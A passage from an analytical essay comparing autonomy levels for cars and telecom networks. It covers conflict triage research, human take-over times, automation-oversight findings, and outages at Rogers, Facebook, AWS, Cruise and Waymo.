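Intervening also uses computing time and disturbs loops that may be working well. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) therefore presents a controller that first decides whether a conflict is worth resolving. The simulation had nine radio units, 100 users and four applications, which managed handovers, load balancing, coverage and energy saving (by switching off underloaded cells). For each conflict, the controller estimated how much harm the best remedy would prevent and subtracted a penalty for applying it. It then intervened, waited for more evidence or left the conflict alone.

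Over 30 runs, the simulation produced an average of 118.3 conflicts per run. The controller deferred 66.8% of them, intervened in 19.8% and tolerated 13.4%. The researchers compared it with three simpler policies:

| Policy | Interventions per run | Net benefit per intervention | Net benefit per conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 0 | Not applicable | 0.000 |
| The proposed controller | 23.4 | 0.132 | 0.027 |
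| Always intervene | 118.3 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Intervene whenever the expected net benefit is positive | 53.0 | 0.103 | 0.047 |

Wadud and colleagues emphasise that their controller gains 3.9 times as much per intervention as always intervening does. But an operator presumably cares about the total effect on its network. By that measure, the controller does worse than always intervening, and the simple rule in the last row does best. The controller would be preferable only if interventions had drawbacks that the model leaves out.

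The benefits also come from the formula the controller uses to make its decisions, not from measurements of service. The researchers tuned and tested this formula on the same simulated network. They acknowledge that it is a stand-in defined by the operator and that they haven't shown it predicts actual losses better than other models would.

The formula illustrates how settings chosen in advance can decide a conflict between goals. It multiplies a severity score for the two applications by the observed drop in performance, then adjusts the result for context and for past conflicts. Load balancing and energy saving have the lowest severity score of any pair, 0.018. Even if performance collapsed completely and every other factor were at its maximum, the estimated loss would be:

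0.018 × 1 × 2.25 × 2 = 0.081

The controller intervenes immediately only if the net benefit is above 0.18. With these settings, the net benefit of resolving a conflict between load balancing and energy saving can never reach that threshold, however badly customers are affected. At best, the controller would act after deferring the conflict twice. This delay may not matter, since it lasts only 20 milliseconds in the simulation. But if the estimate is low enough, the controller would tolerate the conflict instead.

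The controller also has a simple way to detect when it has reached its limits, which is one part of what a network domain description would need. If its uncertainty about a conflict is above 0.70, it waits even when the expected benefit is high. After two deferrals, it applies the best available remedy anyway. A Level 3 car that reaches its limits has to request help from a person, but no person could respond within 20 milliseconds.

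It is hard to know how often these conflicts would affect customers, because the evidence comes from simulations and very small testbeds. *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (2026) lists two physical testbeds in its table of earlier work, one with a single phone and the other with three. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) tests a decision layer in a control loop where coverage and energy saving compete over transmit power, but the network is simulated. Wadud and colleagues explain that safety and reliability policies restrict experiments on live networks, and that most of the applications are not open source.

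Vendors could reduce conflicts by sharing more about what their applications are doing. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) cites earlier research that found a trade-off between resolving conflicts effectively and keeping each vendor's application independent. This is awkward for Open RAN because part of its appeal is that operators can combine applications from companies that don't coordinate with each other.

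Someone also has to set the priorities. In the design by Wadud and colleagues, the operator weights each performance measure by how critical it is. Other settings, including how much that weight counts, can come from the operator's priorities or from calibration. The researchers used a random search that tried 24 sets of values. If an engineer decides how much a dropped call matters compared with a saved kilowatt-hour, people are still setting the intent, as they should at Level 4. If a search procedure picks the values and nobody reviews them, the system has made part of that decision, even though the operator may still call its network Level 4.

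## What each level asks of the people overseeing the system

An engineer overseeing a network might decide how much a dropped call matters or approve every restart, and these are very different jobs. Oversight includes at least five jobs. A level of autonomy is useful to a car owner or network manager only if they can work out which of these jobs it leaves to people and whether people can do them.

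### Five jobs

- **Doing the task.** A driver steers, or an engineer traces a fault by hand.
- **Supervising continuously.** A person watches the system all the time and corrects it without waiting for an alert.
- **Standing by.** A person may do something else but must take over when the system asks or has obviously failed.
- **Approving single actions.** The system proposes an action and waits until a person agrees.
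- **Setting goals and limits.** A person decides in advance what the system should achieve and what it must not do.

Neither scale uses these names, but the duties on both fit them fairly well:

| Level | Person in the car | Network staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does the task | Do the task |
| 1 | Does either the steering or the speed control and supervises continuously | Do most of the task, with tools for repetitive steps |
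| 2 | Supervises continuously | Do part of the diagnosis, choose the remedy and approve single actions |
| 3 | Stands by | Confirm the diagnosis and approve single actions |
| 4 | Has no duty while the feature is on | Share the setting of goals, approve high-risk commands and stand by for unfinished repairs |
| 5 | Has no duty while the feature is on | Have no assigned job |

The table leaves out some goal-setting. The person in the car chooses the destination at every level, and network staff set all the goals up to Level 3.

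Under SAE's 2016 wording, reproduced in Inagaki (2016), a driver using a Level 2 feature has four duties "at all times". She must do whatever part of the driving the system does not do, supervise the system and intervene when safety requires it, decide when to switch it on or off, and take over completely whenever necessary. On a quiet motorway, it is hard to tell by watching a driver whether she is doing all of this or daydreaming.

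The two scales differ most at Level 3. Both rely on a person to respond, but if that person doesn't answer, the engineer's base station stays off, whereas the driver's car is still moving at motorway speed.

A passenger in a Level 4 car has nothing to do, but the staff of a Level 4 network have three jobs. TM Forum describes the step to Level 4 as a move from systems assisting humans to humans assisting machines. A manager who expected the network to need as little attention as the car would therefore have too few people on duty.

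### Watching a system that rarely fails

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that people are bad at continuous supervision because most of the time nothing happens. She was writing mainly about process plants, where designers automated normal running and left a person to handle abnormal conditions. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable takes them off the routine work, but leaves them with whatever the designer could not automate.

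Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from 1950, states that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

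If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and considers more factors, the person overseeing it can't check in real time that it is following its rules. She can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" when the computer was given the job because human judgement wasn't good enough. The problem seems worse for a telecom system that adjusts thousands of cells than for a car, because a driver can usually see when the car is about to hit something.

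Earlier studies of how Level 2 driving affects drivers' attention had mixed results, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, a meta-analysis by Vasta and Biondi (2025). Some experiments found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers glanced away from the road much more often.

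Supervision can fail even when it is somebody's entire job. On 18 March 2018, Uber was testing a driving system in Tempe, Arizona, with one paid operator in the driver's seat. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator was looking down towards her phone for most of that time. The system had been driving for 19 minutes, well under the half-hour or so that Bainbridge gives as the limit for effective monitoring.

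The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. They named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one some months earlier. It filmed its operators, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings.

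The crash is weak evidence for any particular limit on attention, because the operator was looking at a phone, not trying to watch the road and failing. It is better evidence about how companies organise supervision. Uber relied on one person to catch whatever the system missed, and hardly anyone checked that she did.

### The trade-off between routine work and recovery

A system that does more of the work may leave people less able to take over when it stops. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested this with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more within one of the four stages of information processing, or if it also covered later stages, such as choosing an action.

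They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by results, then measured the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the results always rose with automation, and −1 means they always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
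| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people felt it | 12 | −0.24 |

With more automation, people performed better in normal operation but worse when they suddenly had to do without it. The effect on workload was weak, and workload rose in some experiments and fell in others.

Onnasch and colleagues thought the most important boundary was between systems that only analyse information and systems that also help to select an action. In the six experiments that compared systems across this boundary, the degree of automation had a correlation of 0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. They recommended that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual work is a serious concern.

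The −0.90 correlation comes from very little data. According to the paper's results table, only two of those six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, with correlations of −0.82 and −1. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to the researcher David Kaber, doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces at all. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. This is a fair caution against using the correlations to forecast performance in a control room, but it doesn't give managers any reason to expect their staff to recover more easily than the students did.

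If the finding does carry over to networks, the dangerous step is from analysis to decision, which systems start to take at Level 3 in TM Forum's table. But in ETSI's description of fault handling, a Level 2 system already suggests the remedy, so staff could start to lose practice in choosing remedies before the table shows any change in who decides.

### How quickly drivers take over

The fallback-ready user at Level 3 has to notice the request to take over, understand what is happening, choose a response and get her hands and feet back to the controls before she can steer or brake. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants to measure how long this takes. The experiments covered Level 2 and above. Take-over time ran from the request, or from the event that required the takeover if there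 was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

The average of the 520 mean times they collected was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels about 91 metres. The individual means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. To see what made the difference, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment:

| Change in the conditions | Effect on mean take-over time |
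|---|---|
| A longer time budget before the system reaches its limit | 1.35 s slower |
| A device in the driver's hand | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 s slower |
| A visual task with the hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| A request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
| The driver's second take-over instead of her first | 1.00 s faster |
| A request by sound or vibration instead of only a visual one* | 1.41 s faster |

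*Based on five or fewer studies.

Drivers took longer to take over when they were given more time. The mean of almost 20 seconds comes from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so nobody had to hurry. Take-over times therefore partly reflect how urgent the situation seemed, and Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

Practice affects response times, so 2.72 seconds may be a poor estimate for ordinary traffic. A participant who has already taken over once during a study knows what the request means and expects another, while the owner of a Level 3 car might go months between requests. Also, only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and nobody in a simulator risks an injury by responding late.

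The slowest drivers matter more than the average driver. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) points out that some participants may have been much slower than the mean, and that collisions happen among these outliers. In the countdown experiment, the standard deviation was 9.3 seconds. Across the studies, conditions with a longer mean also had a wider spread (the correlation was 0.82), so whatever slows the typical driver probably slows the slowest drivers even more.

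A driver can also take over quickly but badly, for example by swerving into an occupied lane. Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, says the 2019 meta-analysis found that longer time budgets generally lengthen take-over time and improve take-over performance. But Martens and Zhang state that the meta-analysis covered only take-over time, not quality. The claim about quality appears in a 2015 review of 11 studies, which Zhang and colleagues summarise. According to that review, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to a later one, ten seconds is adequate.

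The ten-second requirement is demanding for the car, which covers 333 metres in that time at 120 km/h. The system has to either recognise the end of its operational design domain that far ahead or keep driving safely beyond it.

### Inagaki and Sheridan's case against Level 3

The evidence on take-over times covers drivers who did respond. Inagaki and Sheridan (2018), in *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*, are concerned with those who don't. Thomas Sheridan is the co-author of the ten levels of 1978. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

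1. At Level 3, the user may stop watching the road, so the system has to ask her to take over when it can't continue.
2. The system chooses the moment and allows a limited time, so she may fail to respond before it runs out.
3. A complete design for the request must therefore include what the system does if she doesn't respond.
4. With the best design for the request, the car does more than the name "conditional driving automation" conveys.
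5. The definition of Level 3 is therefore incomplete, and the scale lacks at least one level.

Inagaki and Sheridan derive the optimal request mathematically and offer two ways to repair the scale. An example illustrates the third and fourth premises. Suppose two cars approach the end of a traffic jam and signal their users to take over, but both users are asleep. One car switches itself off when the time runs out, while the other slows to a stop in its lane. Both cars can be Level 3, although most people would rather be in the one that stops.

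Designers have to plan for a driver who doesn't answer a request to take over, especially if thousands of cars issue these requests every day. Drivers in experiments usually take over within a few seconds, and a system could watch the driver and refuse to run if she closes her eyes, but this only makes an unanswered request less likely.

SAE International has a better reply to the fourth premise. The 2021 edition of its J3016 taxonomy illustrates a Level 3 sequence in which the user fails to take over and the car uses a "failure mitigation strategy, such as stop-in-lane". A feature may also do more than its level requires. On this view, both cars are Level 3 because their designs rely on the user to perform the fallback, and the emergency stop is an addition that Level 3 doesn't require.

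That reply defends the consistency of the levels but concedes much of the criticism. A buyer who knows only that a feature is Level 3 can't tell what it will do if she falls asleep, which may be what she most needs to know. Adding a level would make the difference clear, but everybody who has written "Level 3" into a law or a contract would have to decide which of the two they meant. Inagaki and Sheridan seem right that the definition leaves out the worst case, but regulators could fix this more simply by requiring an automatic stop at Level 3 and leaving the numbering alone.

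### Taking over a network

Staff at a Level 4 network also have to stand by in case the system can't finish a repair. Until Level 5, TM Forum expects people and machines to keep working together, mainly so that control can pass between them with as little disturbance as possible.

Network engineers usually have more time to respond than drivers do. They can leave a frozen base station for several minutes while they work out what has happened, and Bainbridge considered manual intervention workable in processes that people can leave alone for that long. She thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds. She argued that a process should not be built if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

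The engineer's main difficulty is not knowing the current state of the network. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An engineer who receives one unfinished repair at 3 a.m., after the system has handled everything else that night, has had no such preparation.

The automation may also have hidden the problem. Bainbridge warns that a controller can compensate for a developing failure, masking the trend until the failure is beyond control. In a radio network, neighbouring cells might increase their power to make up for one that is slowly failing. Customers would notice nothing, and the engineer would not learn of the fault until the neighbouring cells had no power left to add.

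Skills also decline without use. Bainbridge observed that the automated plants of her day relied on the experience of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. TM Forum's design has the same weakness, because it relies on people for manual takeover while its business objectives include moving at least a set number of employees to other work. China Mobile, which wants a "lights-out factory" where no human intervenes between steps, reports that each person now maintains 20% more sites on average, so each presumably knows any single site less well than before.

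Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because staff rarely have to intervene.

Researchers have published few studies of network operations centre staff working with automation or AI agents, so most of this discussion relies on analogy with plants, aircraft and cars. Telecom operators mainly publish results for normal work. The Saudi operator stc, for example, reports in TM Forum's guide that it replaced more than five monitoring portals with one and cut the time needed to locate a network fault from two hours to 15 minutes. These are the company's own figures, and they reflect the benefit of a better display without showing how staff cope when automation has just failed.

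A direct test would not be hard to design. One group of experienced engineers could work through a simulated night of faults with an AI agent that stops halfway through, while a comparison group handles the same faults by hand from the start. The difference in how quickly and accurately the two groups diagnosed the remaining faults would show how much relying on the agent had impaired the first group's diagnosis.

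### Approving high-risk commands

TM Forum's table assigns all decisions at Level 4 to the system, but its design for fault management still requires a person to review high-risk commands. The design oddly lists this review as an example of a "necessary site visit". It also requires manual review of certain automatic repairs, but doesn't specify which repairs or what makes a command high-risk.

Reviewing every command would be impractical. Suppose the systems in a network propose 1,000 changes a day and an engineer needs two minutes to check each one:

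1,000 × 2 minutes = 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours

The operator would need more than four people a day, each doing nothing else for a full eight-hour shift. If they reviewed only the riskiest 5%, the work would shrink to something one person could fit into a morning:

50 × 2 minutes = 100 minutes

The other 950 changes would then take effect without human review, so the risk rating would be the only check on them. Suppose ten of each day's 1,000 changes are dangerous and the rating puts eight of them in the top 50. The other two would take effect every day, and a more careful reviewer couldn't stop them because she would never see them.

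Two minutes may also be too short for the changes she does see. If a proper check of a dangerous command takes half an hour, 50 checks take 25 hours. The operator then has to hire more reviewers, review fewer changes or accept quick approvals. A reviewer who has approved the last 200 proposals without finding a mistake may not read the next one closely, like the plant operators who wrote down numbers without noticing them.

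Setting limits in advance avoids some of this. An engineer can decide that no system may restart two neighbouring base stations at once, and the rule then applies to all 1,000 changes without taking more of her time. But she can only forbid actions she has thought of. Bainbridge makes the same point about operating procedures, which cannot cover every possibility, so designers expect operators to fill in the gaps. Limits work best for known dangers, and approval is more useful for unusual proposals, provided the rating marks them as unusual.

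### The Rogers outage

Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecom operators, lost its mobile and internet services across the country on 8 July 2022. The outage lasted about 26 hours and affected more than 12 million customers. Staff upgrading the core of the network had removed a filter from the configuration of some routers. Without the filter, a flood of routing information overwhelmed the core routers and crashed them.

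Xona Partners, a consultancy, reviewed the outage for the CRTC, Canada's telecom regulator. It found that Rogers had initially rated the whole seven-phase upgrade as high-risk, but that Rogers's risk-assessment algorithm lowered the rating after the earlier phases succeeded. The sixth phase, which included removing the filter, therefore went ahead as low-risk. Xona Partners considered this contrary to industry norms, which call for close scrutiny of such a change and a laboratory test before it reaches the live network.

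People planned and made the change that caused the outage, so the outage was not a failure of a Level 4 network. But an algorithm rated the change's risk, and a Level 4 operator that reviews only high-risk commands depends on such ratings. If Rogers had sent an expert reviewer the 5% of its changes rated riskiest, a change with a low rating would probably not have been among them.

The algorithm treated a run of successes as evidence that the next phase was safe. Five successes would be weak evidence even if all the phases were alike, because five phases that each had a one-in-five chance of failing would still all succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). And the phases were not alike, since removing the filter exposed the core routers to a danger that the earlier work had not.

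A calculation in TM Forum's guide has a similar limitation. It estimates the number of major faults caused by network changes as:

(1 − success rate of major changes) × number of major changes

After five successes in five attempts, the formula would predict no faults. It also counts every major fault equally, whether it cuts off a suburb or a country. The formula is meant to measure the business value of automation and may be good enough for that, but an operator should not use it to decide which changes people don't need to review.

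A rating could instead depend on how much damage a mistaken command could do. A reviewer would then check any change to what the core routers accept, even if the previous hundred changes had gone well. Presumably few commands can take down a whole network, so the extra work should be manageable. A reviewer might still not have stopped this change, because removing a filter can look like routine tidying. She would have needed to know what the filter was blocking or to insist on the laboratory test.

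## What happens when the automation fails

Any reviewer will miss some dangerous changes, and equipment breaks regardless of approvals, so cars and networks both need a safe way to fail. The SAE scale separates Level 3 from Level 4 by whether the car can fail safely without a driver taking over, but TM Forum's table has no row for safe failure.

### Driving, fallback and a safe stop

SAE International treats normal driving, the fallback and reaching a minimal risk condition as three separate functions. Suppose a Level 4 car is driving normally through a city when one of its computers fails. In the fallback, it switches to a backup computer, slows down and steers to the side of the road. Once it has parked with its hazard lights on, it has reached a minimal risk condition and the fallback is over. SAE International mentions weighing the risks of driving on, pulling off the road and stopping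 on the spot, but it sets no minimum for how safe the result must be.

The driving system can do all of this only while it still works. If the main power and the backup both fail, it can't steer the car anywhere. Some cars have a failure mitigation strategy, a separate function that brings the car to a controlled stop wherever it is. The same function can stop a Level 3 car whose user sleeps through a request to take over. SAE International leaves it out of the levels because it acts only after the driving system has switched off or broken down. Such a stop therefore doesn't count as a fallback, although it may look identical to the driver behind if a fallback also stops the car in its lane.

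### Is a Level 4 network really at Level 3?

In a network, repairing faults is part of normal operation. A system that restarts a frozen base station is like a car that brakes for a ladder in the road. The fallback begins when the repair system itself can't continue, perhaps because it can't find the cause of a fault, has lost its data or has crashed.

When the automation fails, TM Forum's Level 4 design for fault management hands the case to staff. Under SAE's rule, a system that relies on a person for the fallback, even occasionally, is at Level 3, so most Level 4 networks with engineers on call would be at Level 3. This conflicts with TM Forum's descriptions of Level 3 as still relying on human oversight and Level 4 as able to manage itself.

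The engineers arguably work more like a breakdown crew than like a fallback-ready user. A Level 4 car that has parked itself after a failure also needs people to collect it. In one of SAE International's examples, a delivery vehicle breaks down and parks at the side of a campus road, and a remote driver steers it back to its yard. The vehicle is still Level 4 because it reached a minimal risk condition before anyone helped.

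It matters whether people step in before or after the system has reached a stable state. Suppose a repair agent cannot fix the frozen base station, so it undoes its changes and opens a ticket while neighbouring cells carry the calls. The engineer can take an hour to deal with it, as with a Level 4 car. But if the agent stops after changing half of the routers in a region, and the changed ones can no longer communicate with the rest, the engineer has to act at once and is in a position much closer to that of a Level 3 car's user.

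The reply works for any scenario in which the system can always reach a stable state by itself. None of TM Forum's five activities covers this ability, so two scenarios could have the same Level 4 result even if the system has it in only one of them.

### Does a network have a minimal risk condition?

A parked car is fairly safe because most of the danger came from its movement, but a network that stops carrying traffic also stops carrying emergency calls. A partial network failure can be worse for an emergency caller than a complete one. A phone can often place an emergency call through a competitor's network if its own has disappeared, but in the Rogers outage many phones stayed attached to radio sites that were still transmitting although the core network behind them had failed.

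A safe state for a network has to keep at least some services running. Each of the four obvious candidates fails under some conditions.

Rolling back means restoring the configuration from before the last change. It works if that change caused the trouble, the old version still exists and the controller can reach the equipment. It cannot fix a severed fibre. It can also make matters worse if the rest of the network has changed since. For example, if engineers have upgraded the core to require new settings, a base station that returns to its old ones may lose its connection.

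Freezing the configuration blocks all further changes, which prevents faulty automation from doing more damage and lets engineers study a network that isn't changing. But a freeze also leaves existing damage in place and blocks the regular changes a network needs to keep up with customer demand. If an operator froze everything at 4 a.m., the carriers that the energy-saving system had switched off for the night would still be off at rush hour.

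Isolating a domain means cutting off the faulty part of the network so that the fault can't spread. This works when the fault is local and the rest of the network has enough capacity to run without that part. Customers in the isolated domain may be unable to reach emergency services unless the operator has provided another route. If the rule for isolating a domain applies to every domain at once, no connected network is left to protect.

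The final candidate is to run on the last good state, where the equipment loses its controller but keeps forwarding traffic using the instructions it already has. This is probably the closest to a minimal risk condition, since nobody has to do anything to reach it. However, it is temporary, because the stored instructions gradually stop matching the network as phones move to new cells, security credentials expire and links break.

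A car can stay parked for days, but a network's fallback states mostly just give the operator time to respond. The operator could still define something like a minimal risk condition for each scenario by stating which services must keep running, with emergency calls as the first priority, and how long they can run without human attention.

### Facebook's lost tools

Two large technology companies have published detailed accounts of outages that put these candidates to the test. Neither was assessed on TM Forum's scale, but both companies run very large networks mostly through software. Facebook (2021) describes the outage of 4 October 2021 as follows:

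1. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the capacity of the backbone, the fibre network between Facebook's data centres, disconnected all of it. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but the tool had a bug.
2. Facebook's smaller sites run its name servers, which translate web names into the numerical addresses that computers use. These servers could no longer reach the data centres. As designed, they responded by withdrawing the routes that lead the rest of the internet to them. They were still working, but nobody could find them.
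3. Engineers lost their normal remote access to the data centres, and the separate network kept for emergencies was down as well. The loss of the name servers also broke many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate.
4. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres in person. Security measures designed to keep intruders out slowed them down, and the routers were hard to modify even for somebody standing next to them.
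5. Once the backbone was back, engineers restored services gradually. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return could have endangered anything from the electrical systems to the caches.

The rule in the second step makes sense when one site loses contact with the data centres, because that site should stop attracting traffic and leave the work to the others. But the rule works only if the other sites are healthy, and when the backbone failed, every site followed it at once.

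The third step has no real equivalent in a car. A fallback-ready user may be slow or distracted, but the steering wheel is still in front of her. Network engineers often reach their controls through the network they are trying to repair, so the fault that requires them to take over can also cut off their access. An operator that relies on its staff to take over should test whether they can reach the controls when the network is down.

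Facebook had run drills that took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, and it credits them for the smooth restart, but it had never simulated losing its entire backbone. It also judged that tighter everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That may be right for a social network, but the same delay would do more harm to a telecom operator's customers, because some of them would be trying to make emergency calls.

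Recovery tools can still depend on the systems they are meant to recover. Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes preparations for a sudden loss of power. The signals that shut down services also shut down the control software coordinating the shutdown and recovery, which left some services waiting for a signal that never came. Meta fixed this by letting the control software ignore power-related shutdown signals.

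### The AWS collision

Late on 19 October 2025, the address of DynamoDB, a database service, went blank in the northern Virginia region of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to two automated programs that were updating the address at the same time.

A program called the planner regularly writes plans that list which machines should receive the traffic for each address. Other programs, called enactors, put the plans into effect. AWS runs three enactors independently in separate locations, so that the others can carry on if one fails. They collided like this:

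1. The first enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, started work and ran into unusually long delays.
2. The planner kept producing newer plans, and the second enactor quickly applied the latest one.
3. The first enactor finally reached the database's main address in the region. Its check was out of date by then, so it replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second enactor was deleting plans that were many generations old, and it deleted this one.
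5. The address was now empty, and the system was left in a state in which no enactor could apply another plan. People had to repair it by hand.

The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers had found the source by 12:38 a.m. and restored the address records by 2:25 a.m. Each program had followed its instructions. AWS had added extra enactors to protect against a breakdown, but the collision could not have happened with only one.

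The first repair took 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted almost 12 hours more. AWS's control software holds a lease on each physical server, which it maintains by checking the server every few minutes. The checks relied on the unavailable database, so leases ran out during the outage. When the database came back, the software tried to renew them across the region, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting selected machines, and by 5:28 every server had a lease again.

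Later that morning, automatic health checks began testing new servers before their network settings had fully arrived. The checks failed even where the equipment was sound, so the system took it out of service, returned it after the next successful check, and sometimes removed it again. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 a.m. by switching off the automatic removal.

| Candidate safe state | Facebook, 2021 | AWS, 2025 |
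|---|---|---|
| Rolling back | Engineers could not reach the routers remotely to undo the disconnection | An old plan replaced a newer one by accident, which led to the empty address |
| Freezing | Would have preserved the disconnection | Would have preserved the empty address, but switching off automatic removal later restored service |
| Isolating a domain | Every name-server site cut itself off | Health checks removed working equipment |
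| Last good state | The name servers still worked but were unreachable | Servers that customers had already started kept running |

Keeping the last good state worked best. Customers kept the servers they had rented before the outage, although they could not reliably start new ones. But the good state did not last everywhere. In Redshift, an AWS service for analysing data, credentials expired on some machines. Automation tried and failed to replace them, and AWS did not finish restoring the affected clusters until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than a day after the original repair.

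A mobile network would probably benefit less from keeping its last good state than AWS did. A rented server can do useful work for hours without new instructions, but a phone that has just been switched on, or has moved a long way, needs a response from the core network before it can receive a call.

The AWS outage also showed that a fallback triggered only when a component stops responding won't help when the component returns invalid data. The company's support centre moved to another region as planned, and AWS had designed it to bypass the account-checking system if that system failed to respond. Instead, the system responded with invalid data, and the support centre locked out legitimate customers.

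AWS later switched off the planner and the enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. This was reasonable because people had already restored the correct addresses. Switching them off at midnight, before that repair, would have kept the database offline.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and stopped with her trapped underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

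Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the system had mistaken the impact for a side collision. The car was designed to clear the lane after a side collision, but in this case it should have stayed where it was. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

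Here the attempt to reach a safe state injured somebody. SAE International defines a minimal risk condition in terms of reducing the risk of a crash, and a car at the kerb is less likely to be hit than one in the middle of the road. The definition doesn't mention a person who has already been struck. Whether the car should move depended on a fact about its surroundings that the system had got wrong. A system that makes such a mistake can choose the wrong response even if its list of possible responses is reasonable.

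In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a collision. The whole fleet had the flaw, but only a rare sequence of events triggered it, so only one car dragged a pedestrian while others continued their trips.

### The Waymo cars that waited

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes a car first sent a request for a remote assistant to confirm its choice. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars proceeded normally early in the blackout, and that the requests increasingly overloaded the system toward evening.

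The cars waited at junctions for answers. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and it says they worked in smaller power cuts. By March 2026, Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That is about 43 cars per operator, even if all 70 were on duty at once.

A ratio like this can work well for months and then fail within minutes. Suppose, as an illustration, that 20 assistants are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 10 requests a minute arrive on a normal evening, hardly anyone waits. If a blackout raises this to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting:

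20 × 30 = 600 requests

600 ÷ 40 = 15 minutes

A car that sends a request for help at that moment waits 15 minutes at its junction, even though each assistant is working as fast as before.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. According to KQED, they were stuck for at least two minutes. The figure may count stops rather than cars, since 1,500 cars would be about half of the national fleet. Waymo also cautioned in a filing to California's regulator that, without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the car needed the assistance it received.

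SFCTA says that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. People had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

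Waymo was not the only cause of the gridlock. The company mainly blames the size of the power cut and the number of dead signals, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the city's rail services also had to cut back. These are fair points, but they don't explain why a car would stay in the path of a fire engine.

### Were the waiting cars at Level 4?

Under SAE's definitions, Waymo's operators provided remote assistance rather than remote driving. Axios reports that they advise the car but do not take control of it. This is compatible with Level 4 as long as the car can perform the fallback if no advice arrives.

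Bryant Walker Smith, who sat on the SAE committee, doubts that this condition was met. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that a car is properly Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits, but arguably Level 3 if it pauses in a live traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not.

Waymo could reply that J3016 allows a minimal risk condition to be a stop in the car's current path, so a robotaxi that is stable and stationary at a junction may already satisfy the definition. The current wording probably supports that reply, which is why Smith has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count. He also warns that SAE may rename the concept "mitigated risk condition", which he considers unfortunate.

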